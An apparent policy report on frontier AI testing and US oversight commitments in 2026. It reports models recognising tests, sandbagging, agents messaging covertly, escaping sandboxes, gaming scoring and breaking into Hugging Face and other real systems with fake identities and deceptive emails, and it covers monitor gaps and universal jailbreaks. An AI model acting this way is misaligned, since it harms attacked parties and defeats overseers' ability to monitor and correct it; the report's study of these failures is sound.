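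Anthropic says that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. The company had already warned in its August risk report that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". cheema thinks these admissions don't go far enough, because Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or in which direction. This is a good criticism. The 43 per cent is almost harmless if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, but if it behaves much better under suspicion, Anthropic's other behaviour results are too optimistic and readers can't correct them.

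Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would behave badly in real use, and that a well-behaved model always passes the test. If a badly behaved model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the tester's estimate to about 5 per cent. If a badly behaved model recognises the test and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 per cent, however many staff worked on the test.

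Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. After Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a UK AISI cyber test, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

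Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. They seem right, since a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. When a model suspects a test, a bad result therefore still counts for a lot, and for more than a good result would.

One way researchers can measure the effect is to find the internal signal that tracks "this is a test", turn it down, and run the same scenario again. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. But it is hard to know whether the researchers have turned down the right signal, and only that one.

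A model could also underperform on capability tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Another limitation Anthropic lists for its risk assessment is that its models may have stronger "covert capabilities" than it believes. UK AISI tested ten detection methods in a game where one team trained some of five models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably. Further training worked better at recovering the hidden abilities, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The sandbagging models had also been trained to do it, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

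### From an exam score to a laboratory

Even if a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested and doesn't deliberately underperform, its score may be a poor guide to harm. Most biology tests measure whether a model can answer questions about laboratory work, but the concern is whether it would help a person do that work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic material. The main question, registered in advance, was whether the people with AI would be more likely to complete the core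 tasks.

In the trial, about 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without it, a difference well within chance. Models of that period could already beat human experts on a virology exam. The trial is strong evidence that an exam score alone isn't enough to estimate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab, where much of the difficulty lies in technique and in noticing that something has gone wrong.

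The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. Only about nine participants finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

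The trial also can't show what later models do. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known biological or chemical weapon. That doesn't refute Hong and colleagues, because they studied models more than a year older, and because Anthropic relied on expert ratings and proxy tests rather than a trial with novices in a laboratory.

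A larger CAISI could pay to repeat the trial for each new model, but time is the bigger obstacle. The laboratory work took a summer and the results appeared the following February, by which point developers had replaced the models. A tester with ten business days before a release can't run such a trial. Governments could still use occasional trials to check how well a model's scores on quick tests predict how much it helps people.

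### What testers have found and developers have fixed

These weaknesses mostly affect claims that a model is safe. Finding a specific flaw is easier, since one example is enough, and the institutes have a good record of doing so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the British government's count of dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in tests before release.

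Perhaps the best public example is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI described it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two new security flaws, which OpenAI's engineers first thought were useless to attackers because of other protections. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which uses hidden instructions to take control of an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

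According to the same account, UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic similarly reports that the two institutes found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response, because patching only that jailbreak would have left the underlying weakness in place.

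Both companies have an interest in presenting these partnerships as a success, and neither account shows how many flaws remained. UK AISI's later work suggests that some flaws usually remain. In February 2026 it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Still, an attacker would have to find a replacement for every repaired flaw, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows that government testers can find flaws that a company's own engineers had examined and dismissed.

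Testers can also compare models without deciding what score would be safe. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These figures can help a government estimate how long it has to prepare hospitals and banks for freely downloadable hacking tools, even if both are somewhat off.

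### Better methods, and what they would cost

Testers could overcome several of these limits with more money for compute to run longer attempts, staff to read transcripts, and a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Better tools would reduce some of these costs. For example, UK AISI has released optstop, which keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is stable.

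Realistic tests are also expensive because they have to be made safe. UK AISI had given agents internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers have it. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run. These precautions are sensible, but restricting the environment makes it less like the real world. Tests may then reveal less of what a model can do, and the model may be more likely to identify the environment as a test. A bigger budget could pay for more convincing simulations, but it will take research to find out whether they stay convincing as models improve.

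UK AISI set out its wider priorities on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to develop new technical practices and controls with companies and later turn the best of them into formal standards, but it is not asking for power to impose them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, had completed its first guide to good evaluation practice in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods would at least let testers compare their results,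 but would not help where no method yet exists.

Jake Taylor proposes public, standardised testing tools that set tasks whose answers a computer can check formally. The clearest example is a mathematical proof, which a checking program accepts only if every step follows. Outsiders could rerun a test without trusting the company or the institute, and a model couldn't pass by giving a lenient judge a plausible wrong answer, though it might still exploit a badly written task. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so testers would have to publish the tool but generate fresh tasks in private. The proposal suits mathematics and much of programming, but it suits biology far less, since no program can check whether a beginner will succeed in growing a virus. It also offers little help with a model that behaves well only when a task looks like a test.

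OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new levels of ability bring complexity that is hard to foresee. A company writing a safety case would have to state assumptions that a table of scores leaves out, such as that the model did not recognise the test, but no one yet has a reliable way to check that assumption.

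Researchers could therefore spend more on evaluation awareness and sandbagging and still not solve either by a given date. In the meantime, the quickest way to find out how a model behaves in real use is to monitor that use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only after Anthropic's staff had begun using it. Anthropic had held a 24-hour review before that wider internal use, but long, networked tasks were hard to recreate in so short a time.

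## Does testing before public release come too late?

A frontier model runs code and takes actions long before the public can use it, first in training, then in the developer's own tests, and then in internal deployment, when staff use it for research and programming. If the model can do damage at any of these stages, a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent that damage.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," in a post that Axios quoted. He thinks a smart misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, would already do harm during training or internal testing.

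The argument is much stronger for misalignment than for misuse by the public. Someone who wants an AI's help building a biological weapon usually has to wait until the model is released, so testing before then still makes sense. A misaligned model could cause harm without any outside user, and inside the company it may run with fewer safeguards and more access to valuable systems. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from outside use was unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for misalignment that the company knew about or that appeared only in certain situations.

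### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it had no plans to release. The training used many agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own. Most were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server and to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team closed some of the security holes and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, but the people leading the response didn't know that agents had been using it to communicate. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

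One of those tests was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck set up a new message board and began looking for ways to cheat. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents from one of the research models did most of this, and agents from GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

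Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was pointless because the agents had worked out answers that the scoring program would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement that they were after the test's solutions.

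Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got an alert about unusual activity on its network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, because it is for the system OpenAI was using in late August, after it had studied the incident.

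The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

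The most important fact for Hobbhahn's argument is that OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. Testers who saw only models headed for release would have missed this one, however much time and money they had. There had been other warnings too. Fortune (2026) reported that the same model had escaped its sandboxes during other tests.

But the breach happened during a safety test, with safeguards deliberately reduced. More testing at that stage, in the same environment, might have caused more breaches.

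### Other tests that reached real targets

Other testers had similar trouble. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. A fourth turned up in August, while the company was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

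The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This account is more convincing, because the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Claude broke into things once it was on the internet.

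A similar case involving Meta emerged within a week. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cites a report in The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation company Irregular had misconfigured the test environment. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, and said the mistake was the same type Anthropic had disclosed.

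In the July tests in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute traced them to a few connected behaviours, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Developers, a private evaluator and a government institute have all run tests in which models attacked real targets, so moving tests earlier or giving them to outsiders doesn't make them safe to run.

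### Testing during training

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares frontier testing with chip manufacturing. Manufacturers who measure wafers at every step can find which step went wrong and still correct it, whereas testing only finished wafers shows just that one has failed. Taylor, who helped set up the US institute in 2023, thinks its staff should have worked inside the AI companies, but the institute had neither the funding nor the access for that.

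Hobbhahn has since worked out part of what such insiders could do. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that outside evaluators test specific claims about how a company watches its own agents. The evaluators would check, for example, whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent that was evading control, and can themselves be trusted, since companies often build them from their own AI models. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Apollo stands to benefit from growing demand for this work, but the idea fits the Hugging Face case well. An outsider who asked in June which activities OpenAI monitored would probably have learned that its cybersecurity tests were not among them. Finding that gap would not have required predicting what the models would do.

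Visits would have to be frequent, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its assessment period ended on 16 March, about two months before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, agrees that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and better monitoring all help, but he told Axios that none of them solves the underlying problem of building a secure box for something "much smarter than you". Testing a model during training still requires running it, so even the earliest test carries some risk. Early tests are also open to the same cheating and evaluation awareness as late ones.

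Chan is right, but the point matters less for the July breach than it may for later ones. OpenAI could have done better without outwitting its agents, because one of its teams had seen warning signs in May and it had monitors that it hadn't turned on. Checks of this kind could prevent a good deal of harm while companies are still making ordinary mistakes, but they will be less useful against a model that can hide its messages and deceive its monitors.

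US federal policy has so far favored testing close to public release instead. Under the voluntary review framework that the White House presented in August, companies can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan writes that officials reportedly told them to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The advantage is that the results apply to the product people will use, but this approach leaves out any model that a company keeps for itself. The framework would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the review. That might restrain internal use for a month, but staff could already have used the model for as long as the company liked.

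### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders can also examine a company's whole argument that its models, including those it uses internally, are safe. In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version of the August risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

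Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent lesser forms of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. If a model did have severe, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm, so its case depends heavily on having ruled out such misalignment.

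METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That should worry anyone who expects the next models to be much better, because this protection weakens as developers make models more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The risk may well be low, but methods that might miss a higher risk provide little evidence of that when they find none.

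The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it. Still, a careful reader of the public report would have been too confident in one of the main safeguards.

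That month METR also published Rein and Kaufman's (2026) *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They spent three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's code and staff and found a number of weaknesses in its monitoring.

### What inside access adds, and what it costs

Testing a finished model can't show whether a company's monitors are switched on or how its staff respond to warnings. It can also give a misleading picture of the model itself. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Someone testing the public product might have run hundreds of trials without seeing an attack, while the same model was running inside the company without those protections.

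Release provides one kind of evidence that earlier tests can't. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats the public's use of Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident as reassuring. This was reasonable, but by then an early version of the model had already broken into a real system during a test, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. Weeks of public use without a major incident are little evidence that a company's own records contain no unnoticed ones.

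Reading those records is expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no payment. If CAISI had to buy the same amount of computing, one investigation would use 4 per cent of its annual appropriation. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

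OpenAI also decided what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events in training during May and most of June, when an earlier check might have done the most good. It also excluded its own handling of the warning signs. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for more in future investigations, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

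Access has improved since then. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

METR's next reports, on 5 November, drew on far more than a single document and dealt with the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October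 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its October review had no redactions, but METR had much less access then. So far, deeper access has improved METR's own knowledge more than other people's ability to check its findings.

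The number of qualified people may be the tightest limit. Six evaluators at each of five leading developers would be 30 people, about as many as CAISI employs.

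## Do voluntary commitments bind AI companies in practice?

METR's team has desks at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and the company could withdraw the invitation. Most outside testing of American frontier models depends on similar voluntary commitments. Companies have been making such commitments to governments since 2023, long enough to judge how well they keep them.

### What became of the earlier promises

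In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems for security, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Nine more companies later signed up.

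In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy to run it. They averaged 17 per cent on this measure, and 11 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 per cent.

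The rubric measures disclosure, though, so a company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, while one that describes excellent precautions and then neglects them could score highly. The average also includes companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which aren't frontier developers, so it probably understates how the leading developers did. The low scores are weak evidence that companies broke their promises, and much better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether they had.

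The next commitments came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to describe what levels of risk the companies would consider intolerable and how they would stay below them. Publishing a document is about the easiest promise for companies to keep and for outsiders to check, but METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one.

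Publishing a safety framework does not settle whether a company is keeping its commitments. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the March release as experimental, said it was keeping them. The commitments were worded loosely enough to support either position.

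In its December 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI the top grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or worse. These grades are more recent than Wang and colleagues' scores, but they also cover things the companies never promised to do, so they aren't compliance rates.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The Trump administration's main attempt to organise pre-release testing is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a similar measure in May. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the new version cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30.

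The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which also does its own hacking, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, before deciding.

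A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building exceeds the threshold. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners would include operators of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for access to covered models. Early access is meant to give defenders time to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

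The 30 days run up to a model's release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer wanted banks to have a model on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public would get it some time after the banks. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers the government two days, or none, still complies with the order.

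The order's threshold for a covered frontier model is based only on hacking ability. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered, even if CAISI's biologists were very worried about it. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It requires the three departments in charge to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials.

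The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the process could leave gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

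A final clause rules out using this part of the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the order as their authority to require a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. Within two weeks of the signing, the government had used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested this might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

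### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn these steps into a working framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, they finished on time. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to discuss the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the administration had no plans to publish it.

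The companies don't have copies of the framework either. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the White House circulated a draft, took the companies' edits, and presented the final version at the August meeting without letting anybody scan or photograph it. The attendees are essentially working from memory. In September, one source summed up the official definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", and sources told Axios that companies still didn't know which models were covered, who would review them, or how to approach the government.

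In a post that Forlini quotes, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology. Rules that are both secret and voluntary are weaker than rules that are only one or the other. Outsiders could at least see which companies ignored public rules, and officials would have to enforce compulsory ones even out of public view. Under the current arrangement, a company could skip the review and nobody outside would have grounds to complain.

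Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking for the framework's release. The signatories to the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), range from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right. They argue that early access to models carries a power to deny or restrict the public's access, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. They accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

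The administration hasn't offered much of a defence for keeping the rules secret. Forlini couldn't establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment, or something else. An official told Axios in September that the White House "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on carrying out the framework, which doesn't explain the secrecy. There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train on published test questions and attackers could learn what the NSA looks for. But this is no reason to hide who reviews a model, how long they have, or what happens if it scores above the threshold. The coalition seems right that the government should publish the rules and keep the test questions secret.

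Smaller developers also have a commercial worry. Sources told Nolan that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This spares their makers some trouble, but it may also push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved", and some open-weight companies don't know whether they could submit a model. That would also exclude the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington, but CAISI can test those anyway, so the gap matters more for competition than for testing.

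### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a lunch Trump held for technology executives on 29 September, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

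In the one-page accord, each company promises to put "robust internal controls" on its models, have an internal team monitor safety, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review what the internal and external auditors report. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of this, or had promised to. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

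Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Companies may be more willing to keep promises they wrote themselves, but they are unlikely to write ones that would burden them much.

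Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Stan doesn't report that either company refused, or explain why they didn't sign. Microsoft has had a testing agreement with CAISI since May, so not signing doesn't mean a company refuses to be tested.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its signatories and supporters disagree about how much it has settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the job as done. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia,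 a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the White House task force that oversees the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
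|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet and review compliance |

Setting dates is an improvement, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the commitment on board meetings is less firm. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. The order of events is also odd, because an auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before that meeting, and the company might not finish its minimum standards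 until the day of the meeting. In their first reviews, the board committees will probably rely on what company staff tell them.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five deadlines requires a company to publish an audit, show it to the government, fix what the auditor finds or hold back a model in the meantime. They also don't specify how much an auditor gets to see. A company could meet every deadline without having learned anything new about its models by February.

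### Is the incident-reporting rule really a rule?

Ten days after the accord, the SI Force issued something that sounded much more like an order. On 8 October Anthropic had told the State Department that during testing one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them, and no agency's systems were compromised.

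The SI Force responded the next day in a statement to Axios. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force told all AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and that it considered this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Within days, the task force's leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", half-hearted fixes or companies that refused to take responsibility.

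The SI Force's statement almost certainly isn't legally binding. A White House task force needs a statute to impose a legal duty on private companies, and Axios reported in September that Congress had not passed one on AI incidents. The SI Force didn't specify any penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The charter it adopted that day gives it until about 12 February to work out how the government should handle the technology.

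The duty to report also came before the reporting system, which Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of it, still had to build. "Delayed notification" means little without a time limit. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). By that standard, Anthropic's August incidents would have been late if it had known about them in August, but the public accounts don't establish when it found out.

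In November the task force changed its approach. Its officials recommended that federal agencies ease liability to encourage companies to disclose incidents, according to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog, gives the period as at least 12 months and describes the reporting as voluntary. If that is accurate, reporting that was compulsory in October had become voluntary by mid-November. The recommendation also departed from the administration's earlier enthusiasm for liability, which Eastland had described a month before in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

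The change may still have been sensible. Anthropic discovered its models' earlier break-ins by searching its own transcripts, and a company that expects punishment for what it finds has a reason not to search. Protection from regulators would weaken that reason. It would work better alongside a legal duty to report incidents, if it covered only companies that reported promptly. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill from June, would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Secretary.

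### Can pressure do the work of law?

Sceptics can find plenty of support in this record. Eight of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had no published policy when METR counted. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord, and the SI Force went ahead and held its December meeting with the six companies that had signed. When Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, Britain had no rule to stop it. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

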